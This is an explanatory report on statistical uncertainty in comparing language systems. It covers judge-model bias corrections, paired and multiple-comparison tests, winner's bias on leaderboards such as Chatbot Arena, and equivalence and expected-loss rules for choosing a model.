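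Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true share, except at a few values where the judge's mistakes cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, the correction reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models tested. But the intervals around the corrected win rates were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

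### Combining the judge with human ratings

A team with 200 human ratings could also use them without the judge. In the example, human ratings of 200 randomly chosen reports would give an interval of about 0.65 to 0.78, narrower than the corrected judge's 0.64 to 0.79. Lee and colleagues calculate that, even in the most favourable case, a corrected judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must have both at or above about 85% to be more precise than the same number of human ratings. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

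Prediction-powered inference combines the human ratings with the judge's scores. In its simplest form, it takes the judge's average over the large set of texts and adds the average human-minus-judge difference on the texts that people rated. A refined version weights the judge's scores according to how well they predict the human ratings. With 200 randomly chosen human-rated reports and 1,000 others that only the judge scored, the interval in the example would be about 0.67 to 0.76.

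*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found in simulations that prediction-powered methods had less bias and more efficient intervals than the sensitivity and specificity correction. But Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference needs human-rated texts that are representative of the texts under evaluation. If the rated texts come from an older collection with a different share of acceptable texts, the estimate is biased. The sensitivity and specificity correction still works in that case, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

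### When the judge's errors differ between systems

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for two systems, its mistakes shrink the measured gap between them but don't reverse it. In the example, a true gap of 10 points would appear as a gap of 7. But the rates may differ between systems, for instance because the judge may overlook more errors in fluent texts.

Suppose 70% of the reports from each of two systems are acceptable, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both. Its specificity is 0.8 for system A but only 0.6 for system B, whose errors are harder to spot. The judge will accept 69% of A's reports and 75% of B's. With 1,000 reports from each system, even an unpaired test would give this gap a p-value of about 0.003, although the systems are equally good. Correcting both scores with A's sensitivity and specificity would widen the false gap from 6 points to 8.6, because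 the correction divides it by 0.7 (0.9 + 0.8 − 1).

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data when comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. The table shows the estimated difference in accuracy (Gemma minus Qwen) with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 0.003 | 0.048 |
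| Raw judge scores | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) |
| Corrected with shared rates | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) |
| Corrected with separate rates | −0.037 (−0.176 to 0.081) | −0.002 (−0.635 to 0.528) |
| Prediction-powered, separate ratings | −0.009 (−0.084 to 0.059) | 0.149 (0.059 to 0.237) |

Gemma was better in biology, but the raw scores and the shared correction both showed a clear lead for Qwen. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity for Gemma added up to only 1.09, where 1 would mean its verdicts contained no information. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right but overestimated the difference, and its interval excluded the true value.

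These are factual exam questions in two subjects, so the size of the errors may differ for summaries or reports. The results still show that a team needs human ratings of both systems' outputs before it can trust a judge's comparison. Ratings from another language or subject are a poor substitute. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that language models agreed with human annotators as well as the annotators agreed with each other on some tasks, but the level of agreement varied substantially between language pairs, domains and rating schemes.

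### What a checked metric can still support

Scores can still help in choosing a system. Significant COMET gaps matched the annotators' preference on 95% of pairs in the 2021 Microsoft data, and large ROUGE gaps usually ranked summarizers correctly. Deutsch and colleagues also expect that consistent gains in scores over several years reflect better systems on average, even if many of the individual improvements are not real. The evidence that a higher score means a better system is weakest when the gap is small and both systems are good.

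A metric's usefulness also depends on which qualities readers care about. On SummEval, *References Matter* found that BERTScore correlated best with human ratings of single summaries for every quality except factual consistency, where averaged ROUGE and METEOR, another word-matching metric, did better. Most of these correlations were weak, so a metric that helps rank systems may be nearly useless for deciding which of two summaries is better.

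For close comparisons, a metric can reduce the number of human ratings needed instead of replacing them. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* applies prediction-powered inference to the difference between two systems. People rate both systems' outputs on some of the items, and the metric scores both systems on all of them. The estimated difference in quality is

average of (human difference − λ × metric difference) on the rated items + λ × average metric difference on the other items

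where λ is the weight given to the metric. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the metric is not, because the first average removes whatever bias the second one adds. This requires the rated items to be a random sample of the whole set.

With many unrated items and the best choice of λ, the share of human ratings saved is about r², where r is the correlation between the human and metric differences across items. At a correlation of 0.5, a team would need 300 rated items to match the precision of 400 rated items without the metric. At 0.2, it would need 384. ROUGE correlates weakly with ratings of single summaries, so it would probably save little work in summarization.

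## What unreported uncertainty does to papers and rankings

A program can compute an interval or a paired test from stored scores in seconds, yet most papers that compare language systems publish neither.

### How often papers report uncertainty

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, by Marie, Fujita and Rubino, examined 769 papers that compared at least two translation systems and were published between 2010 and 2020 at the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The share that tested whether a difference between metric scores was statistically significant peaked at 65% in 2011, a year with only 40 papers in the sample, and fell sharply after 2016. A growing share relied on BLEU alone, with no other metric and no human ratings. That share was 74% over the whole period and 82% in 2019 and 2020.

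Copied scores may explain part of the decline. Before 2015, few papers compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers, but in 2019 and 2020 nearly 40% did. A paired test needs both systems' outputs, which copied scores don't include. Of the 218 papers from those two years, 38 relied on BLEU alone, ran no significance test, copied scores, did not use SacreBLEU to make the scores comparable, and compared systems that had used different data.

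Dror and colleagues counted significance tests in papers from all areas of language processing. Of 180 experimental papers at the 2017 ACL conference, 63 reported a test, and 21 of those did not name it. In that year's volume of the association's journal, where reviewing is presumably stricter, 18 of 33 experimental papers reported one. Many authors also wrote "significant" when they meant "large", so the word alone does not show that they ran a test.

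The most recent count, in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), covers benchmarks, the test sets and scoring rules that researchers use to compare models. The team searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024, and 29 experts read the 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The Oxford Internet Institute, in its summary of the review, describes this as 16% using statistical tests, but the share that ran a test may be lower because the count also includes papers that gave only error bars.

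| Survey | Papers | Years | Reported a test or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie and colleagues | 769 on translation | 2010–2020 | 65% in the best year |
| Dror and colleagues | 180 at the ACL conference | 2017 | 35% |
| Dror and colleagues | 33 in the ACL's journal | 2017 | 55% |
| Bean and colleagues | 445 on benchmarks | 2018–2024 | 16% |

The rows do not form a trend, because the surveys covered different kinds of papers and counted different things. Most of the benchmarks behind the 16% used exact matching for at least some of their scores, so that figure is weak evidence about papers that use ROUGE. The figure is also approximate, because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately on the survey's questions.

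Bean and colleagues also recorded how benchmark creators chose their test items. Only 17% of the benchmarks used any random sampling from a defined set of possible items, and 12% relied entirely on data that happened to be available. A confidence interval for such a benchmark can still describe performance on similar items, but it may not apply to the wider ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

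### What the NeurIPS checklist asks for

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist that includes a question about statistics. According to *standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025), the 2021 question asked only whether authors had reported error bars, for example over several random seeds, and by 2023 it also mentioned other information about statistical significance.

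The current question, which *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* (2026) reprints with its answer, asks for error bars that are "suitably and correctly defined" or other appropriate information about significance. Authors should answer yes if they give error bars, intervals or tests at least for the experiments behind their main claims. The guidelines, which also appear in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), ask authors to:

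- name the source of variation that the bars capture, such as the random starting values or the split between training and test data;
- explain how they calculated the bars and what they assumed;
- state whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error;
- avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate.

These requirements would prevent many of the problems described in this report, but the guidelines don't mention paired comparisons or corrections for multiple tests. A paper can meet the requirements by reporting a separate interval for each system, which does not show whether the difference between two systems is significant.

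### Error bars without labels

The symbol ± can stand for several quantities. In the earlier example, a system averaged 0.41 ROUGE-L on 400 discharge letters, with a standard deviation of 0.15. A paper could print this result in three ways:

| What follows the ± | Printed result | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error | 0.41 ± 0.0075 | 0.4025 to 0.4175 |
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 0.41 ± 0.015 | 0.395 to 0.425 |
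| Standard deviation of the letters | 0.41 ± 0.15 | 0.26 to 0.56 |

A range of one standard error on either side of the average contains the true value in about 68% of repeated samples. A reader who mistakes it for a 95% interval will think the score is about twice as precise as it is.

Papers often don't say whether their error bars show one standard error or a 95% confidence interval, so the same plot can represent weak or strong evidence that two systems differ. Suppose the systems have equal standard errors and their bars just touch. If the bars show one standard error, the gap is two standard errors of a single score, or 1.41 standard errors of an unpaired difference, and the p-value is 0.16. If they show 95% intervals, the p-value is 0.006.

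Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found that AI companies have begun to publish more error bars, but that nearly all the bars show standard errors and most are not clearly labelled. Scale AI, a data company, described its bars only as a "range". Anthropic said it computed its bars by bootstrap sampling within problems, but did not say whether they showed a standard error or a confidence interval. The only clearly labelled 95% intervals he found were from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

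### Comparing many systems

A threshold of 0.05 limits false findings to 5% for a single comparison of two equally good systems. A ranking contains many comparisons. Fifteen systems form 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs, so if all fifteen are equally good, a team that tests every pair should expect about five false findings. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁵ = 0.995

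The pairs are not independent, because each system appears in 14 of them. A system that was lucky on this test set may appear to beat several others, so false findings tend to come in clusters. For fifteen equally good systems with normally distributed scores, the chance of at least one false finding is about 0.82, while the expected number of false findings is still five.

Corrections for multiple comparisons use stricter thresholds. With m tests, three common ones work as follows:

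- **Bonferroni** declares a difference only if its p-value is at or below 0.05/m.
- **Holm** sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.05/m, 0.05/(m − 1), 0.05/(m − 2) and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and declares only the differences before it.
- **Benjamini–Hochberg** also sorts the p-values, but compares the k-th smallest with k × 0.05/m. It finds the largest k that meets this condition and declares the first k differences.

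Suppose a team compares a new summarizer with an older one on five data sets. The table shows the sorted p-values and the threshold each correction sets for them.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
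| Differences declared | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Without a correction, the team would declare four.

Bonferroni and Holm both keep the chance of one or more false findings at or below 5%, however the tests depend on each other. Holm always finds at least as many differences as Bonferroni, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except its simplicity. Benjamini–Hochberg gives a weaker guarantee, that on average at most 5% of the differences it finds are false. If it flags 40 of the 105 pairs as different, about two of those may be wrong. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, but leaderboard pairs do not strictly meet these conditions.

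Holm suits a paper whose main claim would fail if one of its comparisons were a false positive. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening of many systems, where a few false positives are tolerable.

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces power. For 105 pairs, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00048, so a gap must exceed 3.49 standard errors instead of 1.96. To detect the same observed gap, a team needs about 3.2 times as many test items. A randomization test also needs more shuffles, because its p-value cannot fall below 1/(R + 1) with R shuffles. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, so no pair could pass the threshold.

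Few researchers correct for multiple comparisons. Dror and colleagues judged that 110 of the 2017 conference papers needed a correction because they compared systems on several data sets, but only 3 applied one. Of the 19 journal papers that needed one, 4 applied it. More papers probably needed a correction, since the average conference paper also used more than two metrics, and each additional metric gives a new system another chance to win.

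### Winner's bias

Rankings draw attention to the system at the top, and its score is usually too high. Suppose ten systems all have a true average of 0.40 ROUGE-L, and their scores have independent standard errors of 0.015. Any one system is as likely to score below 0.40 as above it, but the best of the ten will almost certainly score above it. The highest of ten independent draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.54, so the winner's score averages

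0.40 + 1.54 × 0.015 = 0.423

The winner appears 0.023 better than it is, although nobody has miscalculated anything. The bias grows with the number of systems:

| Equally good systems | Average excess in the winner's score | Average lead over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.023 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.028 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 0.034 | 0.006 |

An ordinary interval around the winner's score does not correct this. With ten equally good systems, the winner's 95% interval lies entirely above the true value 22% of the time.

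The bias is smaller when all the systems run on the same test items, because they share part of the luck. If the systems' scores have correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.9, the winner of ten would score about 0.007 too high instead of 0.023. The bias also shrinks when one system is clearly better than the rest, since it would win without luck. Scoring the chosen system again on new items gives an unbiased estimate of its performance.

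The same bias arises when a team publishes the best of several prompts or model versions. A leaderboard shows how many systems competed, but readers usually cannot tell how many versions a team tried and discarded.

### Selective disclosure on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard on which people vote between two anonymous models' answers, provides an unusually well-documented case. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system i a skill βᵢ and assumes that

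P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

The leaderboard estimates these skills from the votes and converts them into scores, most of which are above 1,000.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied two million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Between January and March 2025, just before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard. Google had 10 in the same period, and academic laboratories had none.

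To measure the benefit, the team submitted two identical copies of one of its own models, Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069. Each score had an interval of about 20 points on either side, so the 17-point gap could easily have arisen by chance. The intervals showed this uncertainty, but the ranking still placed four other models between the two copies. A company could have published the higher score and withdrawn the lower one.

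If those were 95% intervals, the standard error of each score was about 11 points. With 27 identical versions and independent errors, the best would score about 22 points too high on average. But companies test versions that really differ, so part of the top scorer's lead is real. Suppose ten versions have true skills with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each score has a standard error of 11. The best score will be about 35 points above the average version, with about 27 points due to a real advantage and 8 due to luck.

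Singh and colleagues do not separate quality from chance in the gain from submitting several versions. They prove that the best of several versions has a higher expected score than a single submission, but this would be true even if the scores had no error. The size of the gain in their simulation is also unclear, because the paper gives it as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. In a second real test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them, and this gap also reflects both quality and chance.

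Selection is unfair even when the gain is real, because a company with one submission competes against the best of another company's many. The paper recommends that the leaderboard publish every score permanently and limit each company to a few private versions at a time, for example three. The paper discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Any team could repeat the experiment with identical copies, so it does not depend on their judgment.

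### Intervals on ranks

A ranking can show its uncertainty by giving each system a range of ranks. One method uses the results of the pairwise tests. For k systems:

best possible rank = 1 + number of systems that are significantly better

worst possible rank = k − number of systems that are significantly worse

Suppose five systems have the ROUGE-L scores below, and the gap between any two has a standard error of 0.01. Without a correction, a gap is significant if it exceeds 0.0196. With the Bonferroni correction for ten pairs, it must exceed 0.028.

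| System | Score | Printed rank | Range without correction | Range with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.430 | 1 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| B | 0.422 | 2 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| C | 0.412 | 3 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| D | 0.404 | 4 | 2–4 | 1–4 |
| E | 0.370 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With the correction, the data support only the conclusion that E is worse than the other four. Without it, they also support ranking A above D, although the differences between A and C and between C and D are not significant. This pattern is common, so researchers often cannot divide a ranking neatly into groups of equal systems.

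The bootstrap can also give an interval for each system's rank. A program ranks all the systems on each sample drawn from the test set, and the middle 95% of a system's ranks form its interval. These intervals are easy to compute for any metric, including BLEU, but they can be too narrow when systems are nearly tied. Because every sample comes from the same test set, a system that reached first place by luck will also come first in too many of the samples.

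On a leaderboard like Chatbot Arena, rank intervals also depend on the Bradley–Terry model. This statistical model can compare two language models that were never paired by using their results against shared opponents, but only if enough contests link them. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 language models had almost stopped appearing in contests, while only 47 were officially listed as retired. They argue that such removals make the rankings less reliable. An interval calculated from the votes alone would not reveal this problem.

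### Results that look different after a test

Marie and colleagues retested systems from the 2020 WMT translation competition with the paired bootstrap. They also altered one sentence of a system's output to see how this would affect the test result.

| Comparison | BLEU | ChrF |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese–English, NiuTrans and Tohoku | 26.6 and 25.5, significant | 0.535 and 0.536, not significant |
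| Chinese–English, Tencent and Volctrans | 36.8 and 36.6, not significant | 0.648 and 0.653, significant |
| Japanese–English, Tohoku before and after altering one sentence | 25.5 and 18.7, not significant | 0.536 and 0.503, not significant |

In Chinese–English, four systems scored between 36.6 and 36.9 BLEU, and Volctrans was not significantly worse than any system above it. In a paper that reported only BLEU scores, Volctrans would have ranked below WeChat and Tencent. It ranked first on ChrF, significantly ahead of the next four systems, and first in the human evaluation.

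The Japanese–English result shows the risk of relying on the significance test alone. NiuTrans's lead of 1.1 BLEU was significant, but Tohoku ranked first on both chrF and the human evaluation.

Marie and colleagues replaced the translation of one sentence with the same word repeated 10,000 times, which lowered the system's score by 6.8 BLEU, the largest gap in the table. A bootstrap draw leaves out any given sentence about 37% of the time, and in those draws the two sets of outputs are identical. The original output can therefore win at most 63% of the draws, far short of the 97.5% needed for significance. The non-significant result is correct, since one failure is little evidence of how often the system fails. A team should still look for the cause, because a failure of this kind could be serious in real use.

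In *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) developed a program that uses grammatical rules to shorten the input to a language model. They measured how well models could then answer questions about the text, using exact matches, word overlap and a language model as judge. On three data sets of long documents, each tested at four degrees of compression, their method had the highest accuracy in 3 of 12 cases when models answered directly from the shortened text. Its lead in those three cases was at most about half a percentage point, or roughly one of the 200 test questions.

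The team then ran 56 comparisons between the new method and the strongest of seven others, using a bootstrap with 10,000 draws and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction within each data set. None of the new method's wins was significant, nine of its losses were, and the other 47 comparisons were inconclusive. Readers who looked only for the highest number in each column would have missed how uncertain the wins were.

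The comparison was somewhat unfair to the new method. In each case, the team chose the strongest competitor by its score on the same 200 questions, so luck had probably raised that competitor's score. Some of the nine losses may therefore overstate the real difference.

Ma and colleagues rightly warn that an inconclusive result does not show that two methods perform equally well. If one method was right and the other wrong on 30% of 200 questions, the 95% interval for the gap in accuracy would extend about 7.6 points on either side. Ma and colleagues' claim of similar performance is plausible, but the data don't rule out differences that many users would care about. To support a claim of equal performance, the interval would have to exclude every difference large enough to matter.

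### The case against routine testing

Some researchers think requiring significance tests would do more harm than good. A test turns a continuous measure of evidence into a yes or no, so results with p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 are classified differently although the evidence is almost the same. Researchers then tend to treat a significant gain as real and a non-significant one as zero, and both conclusions can be wrong.

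Requiring a significance test also gives authors a reason to search for a small p-value. Suppose two systems are equally good, and a team compares them with three metrics on four data sets. If the 12 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 46%. The team could report only that result, and readers could not correct for the unreported tests.

Another objection to significance tests is that they can create false confidence. A p-value addresses only chance, under the test's assumptions, but authors and readers may treat it as a sign of overall quality. Dror and colleagues cite several researchers who would abandon significance testing, partly because language data rarely consist of independent items, but they themselves prefer to work with statisticians on better tests. A 2022 blog post, *the easygoing relationship between computer scientists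 and null hypothesis significance testing*, complains that computer scientists treat the tests as the standard remedy for every weak comparison, and that many have had little training in data analysis.

Recht objects more to the mandate than to the statistics. He considers the 2021 checklist question reasonable, because many training methods are random and it helps to know whether a result is stable. But he thinks machine learning has advanced by its own practice of testing on held-out data, and that later versions of the checklist impose the habits of a less successful field. In *metascience of pull requests*, Recht (2025) would require only stronger norms of openness about code, data and models.

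Reporting confidence intervals addresses part of this criticism. Intervals from 0.001 to 0.003 and from 0.001 to 0.080 both exclude zero, so both gains are statistically significant, but only the second interval includes gains that might matter. Similarly, an interval from −0.002 to 0.002 shows that any difference is tiny, while one from −0.05 to 0.05 shows that the test set was too small to determine whether there is a larger difference. A paper with room for only one should therefore report the interval for the gap instead of the p-value.

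But readers can also treat an interval as a yes-or-no test by checking only whether it includes zero. Arawjo cites experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014) in which people read error bars on bar charts this way. Participants drew more accurate conclusions from charts whose colour faded gradually beyond the 95% interval. Arawjo proposes a version for AI evaluations that fades through the 99% and 99.9% intervals.

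Intervals do not help with hidden selection either. A team can pick the most favourable of twelve intervals as easily as the smallest of twelve p-values. Dependent items also make both misleading. Marie and colleagues acknowledge the debate over significance tests but still consider them among the most useful checks on a score difference for the effort they take. The evidence supports that view for a comparison the team chose in advance, as long as the paper also reports the size of the gap and its interval.

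Later researchers can't rescore a system from its reported test results and intervals alone. If authors released every system's outputs along with the code, those researchers could rescore the outputs with the same settings and run a paired test, instead of copying a number from a table. They could also check metrics and data sets that the original paper left out.

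## Choosing a model for real use

A hospital or law firm choosing between two models needs more than a confidence interval for the difference in their scores. It also has to decide how large a gain is worth paying for, and what to do if the interval is too wide to show whether the gain is that large. It then needs to check for problems that don't show up in an average score.

### The smallest worthwhile difference

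The smallest worthwhile difference is the smallest gain in a score that would justify choosing one system over another. Each buyer has to work it out from their own costs. For example, a hospital might be comparing two models that draft discharge letters. One costs $0.30 more per letter, and in a pilot each extra 0.01 of ROUGE-L saved about $0.10 of physicians' editing time per letter. The more expensive model therefore pays for itself if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.03 higher.

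The weak point is the assumption that ROUGE-L predicts editing time, since ROUGE often agrees poorly with human judgment. If the hospital can time physicians as they edit both models' letters, it should compare those times instead.

Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, gives advice for medical trials that applies here too. Axelsson suggests asking how large an advantage the standard treatment could have before it outweighed the new treatment's other benefits. Axelsson also suggests that researchers who call a gain noteworthy cannot call a loss of the same size unimportant. By that standard, people who publish gains of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points could not dismiss a loss of one point.

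Researchers sometimes relate the threshold to noise. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) fixed a threshold of 0.02 in advance and later found it close to the average spread between the best and worst of three training runs. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) used 2 percentage points, which was about the smallest difference its paired comparisons could rule out. But noise only determines how small a difference a test can detect, and a buyer's needs have to be judged separately. However the team chooses the threshold, it should do so before seeing the scores, or it can pick one that suits the model it already prefers.

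### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

Let d be the new model's score minus the old model's, and let m be the margin, the largest difference that does not matter in practice. Each claim in the table requires the whole confidence interval for d to lie in a certain range.

| Claim about the new model | Meaning | Where the interval must lie |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | It is better | Above 0 |
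| Worthwhile superiority | It is better by more than m | Above m |
| Non-inferiority | It may be worse, but by less than m | Above −m |
| Equivalence | The two differ by less than m either way | Between −m and m |

*Null regions* (Smiley, Glazier and Shoda, 2023) treats all of these as one kind of test. The null region is the set of values that would make the claim false, and the data support the claim if the interval lies entirely outside this region.

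With an equivalence margin of 0.03, a confidence interval from 0.005 to 0.020 for the new model's improvement supports both superiority and equivalence, because the model is better, but by too little to matter.

Tests for equivalence often use a 90% interval because the usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin, each with a 5% error rate. A 95% interval is stricter, with a 2.5% error rate for each test. The choice can decide the result. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared a small model with GPT-4o mini on a five-point rating scale, using a margin of 0.25 points. The difference was 0.115 points, with a standard error of 0.069. The 90% interval, 0.002 to 0.229, lies inside the margin, so the paper concludes that the models are equivalent. The 95% interval would run from −0.020 to 0.250 and just reach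 the edge of the margin.

A buyer considering a cheaper model usually needs evidence of non-inferiority, since it is fine if the cheaper model turns out to be better. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* recognizes an "efficiency gain" only if a method is non-inferior and the paired 95% interval for the difference in use of a resource, such as computing time, lies entirely below zero. If the documents come in groups, the test must account for the grouping. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test for two classifiers scored on the same grouped data.

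Quality can decline over a series of replacements even if each one passes a non-inferiority test. If a firm changes its model every year and accepts a loss of up to 0.03 each time, the third replacement could be almost 0.09 worse than the original. Axelsson describes the same problem in medicine, where critics call it "biocreep". The firm can avoid it by also comparing each candidate with the original model.

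Insensitive measurements make two systems look alike, which favours a claim of equivalence. Stock phrases in structured documents make measurements less sensitive by shrinking the gap between systems, so the equivalence margin should be smaller for these documents than for ordinary prose.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

A non-significant difference can mean that two models are nearly equal or that the test set was too small. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test for a difference was not significant. Only 23% used a suitable test with a margin set in advance.

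The table gives four possible results for the more expensive model's advantage in ROUGE-L. The hospital can justify the higher price only if the gain is at least 0.03.

| 95% interval | Estimate | p-value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.005 to 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.19 | Choose the cheaper model |
| −0.020 to 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.51 | Collect more data |
| 0.010 to 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.003 | Collect more data |
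| 0.035 to 0.060 | 0.048 | below 0.001 | Choose the dearer model |

The first two results have the same estimate and neither is significant, but only the first rules out a gain of 0.03. The third is clearly significant, but it doesn't show whether the gain is worth the money.

Readers with a different equivalence threshold can use the same intervals. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* makes this easier by reporting the smallest margin at which each pair of systems would count as equivalent. This margin is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval, and for the first result it would be about 0.023.

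If the estimate in the second row stayed at 0.010, the interval would exclude 0.03 once the test set was about 2.25 times as large. But a team that checks the result, adds documents and checks again is more likely to be misled. With two equal batches and a 95% interval at each check, the chance of a false finding rises from 5% to about 8%. The team can bring it back to about 5% by planning both checks in advance and using a 97% interval for each.

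If the true gain is very close to 0.03, even a large test set may not show whether it is above or below that value. The choice then hardly matters, since the extra quality is worth about what it costs.

### Choosing now by expected loss

If the hospital cannot wait, it can choose the model with the smaller expected loss, which is the chance of each possible mistake multiplied by its severity. Suppose first that both models cost the same and that model A leads by 0.010, with an interval of −0.020 to 0.040 and a standard error of 0.0153. If every true gap was equally plausible before the test, A has about a 74% chance of being better. Choosing B because A's lead is not significant would therefore mean choosing the model that is probably worse.

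The size of the possible loss can be calculated too. Let e be the distance between the estimate and the break-even point, σ the standard error, and z = e/σ. The expected loss from choosing the favoured model is

σ × φ(z) − e × Φ(−z)

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(−z) is the share of the curve below −z. The expected loss from choosing the other model is larger by e.

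| Break-even gain for A | Expected loss if A is chosen | Expected loss if B is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same price) | 0.0024 | 0.0124 |
| 0.03 (A is dearer) | 0.0207 | 0.0007 |

If A and B cost the same, A is more likely to be the better choice, even if its advantage is not statistically significant. If A must score 0.03 higher than B to justify its price, B is much more likely to be the better choice.

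Manski and Tetenov (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs* without assuming how plausible each gap was. In one trial, 19 of 99 patients given a new drug combination died, compared with 25 of 100 given standard care. The difference was not significant, and the trial's report concluded that the drugs had no benefit.

They then compared two rules for using a trial of this kind. One adopts the new treatment only if it is significantly better, and the other picks whichever treatment had the better average. If the true death rates were 20% with the new treatment and 25% with standard care, the significance rule would wrongly keep standard care in 86.8% of trials, at an expected loss of 0.868 × 0.05, or 0.043. Picking the better average would be wrong in 21.2% of trials, at an expected loss of 0.011.

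Manski and Tetenov repeated the calculation for all possible death rates and recorded the worst case. With 100 patients per group, the largest expected loss was 0.071 for the significance rule and 0.012 for the rule that picks the better average. The significance rule needed about 4,000 patients per group to do as well.

This comparison treats a mistaken switch and a mistaken refusal to switch as equally bad when the difference in outcomes is the same. Manski and Tetenov accept that one might reasonably favour standard care if it is known to work well, but they thought standard COVID-19 care in 2020 was not known to work well.

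Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, objects to using hypothesis tests to choose treatments because they allow far more of one kind of error than the other without a reason, ignore how much harm each error does, and were designed for only two options. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) replies that decision theory need not replace significance testing, that researchers should choose according to their circumstances, and that it is reasonable to limit false positives without trying to estimate their harm. That is a fair defence for a scientific claim, but a buyer usually knows how harmful each error would be.

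### Whether more data are worth their cost

Expected loss also limits how much the hospital should pay to reduce its uncertainty. Choosing the cheaper model now has an expected loss of 0.0007 ROUGE-L per letter, or about 0.7 cents at $0.10 per 0.01 ROUGE-L. For 50,000 letters, the total is about $340. Even perfect information would be worth no more than that, so the hospital should not pay physicians to write another 125 reference letters. For a company that will generate five million letters, the same expected loss per letter totals about $34,000, and a larger test could easily be worth more than it costs.

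Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026) develop a related measure for public policies in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* Their "A-value" is the highest cost at which another study is still worth running, given the first study's estimate and standard error. It guards against the worst case and needs no assumption about which effects are plausible. The A-value rises with the p-value if the standard error is fixed. When two estimates have the same p-value, the more precise one has the smaller A-value, because the effects still in doubt are smaller. If more data are too expensive to collect, their rule is to choose the option with the higher estimate.

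Across 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout, the median A-value was only about $3,500. The mean was $310,000 because a few decisions gained a great deal from more data. Another study costing $500,000 was worthwhile for three programmes. The calculation leaves out benefits lost while waiting, so it suits choices where a short delay does little harm.

### When each rule fits

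The interval rule is appropriate when a team can wait, when switching is expensive or hard to reverse, or when the result has to convince other people. Vendors and researchers who claim their model is better should have to show it. The rule also suits a hospital whose current system works well and whose staff would need retraining to use a new one.

Comparing expected losses is a good way to choose a model when someone must decide now, the options start on an equal footing, and the harm from a wrong choice is roughly known. A firm picking its first model from two at the same price has no prior reason to favour either, so it should take the one with the higher estimated score. If it can easily switch back, a wrong choice does less harm. A firm that already has a system can include switching costs in the break-even point, which gives the current system a reasonable advantage without a significance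 threshold.

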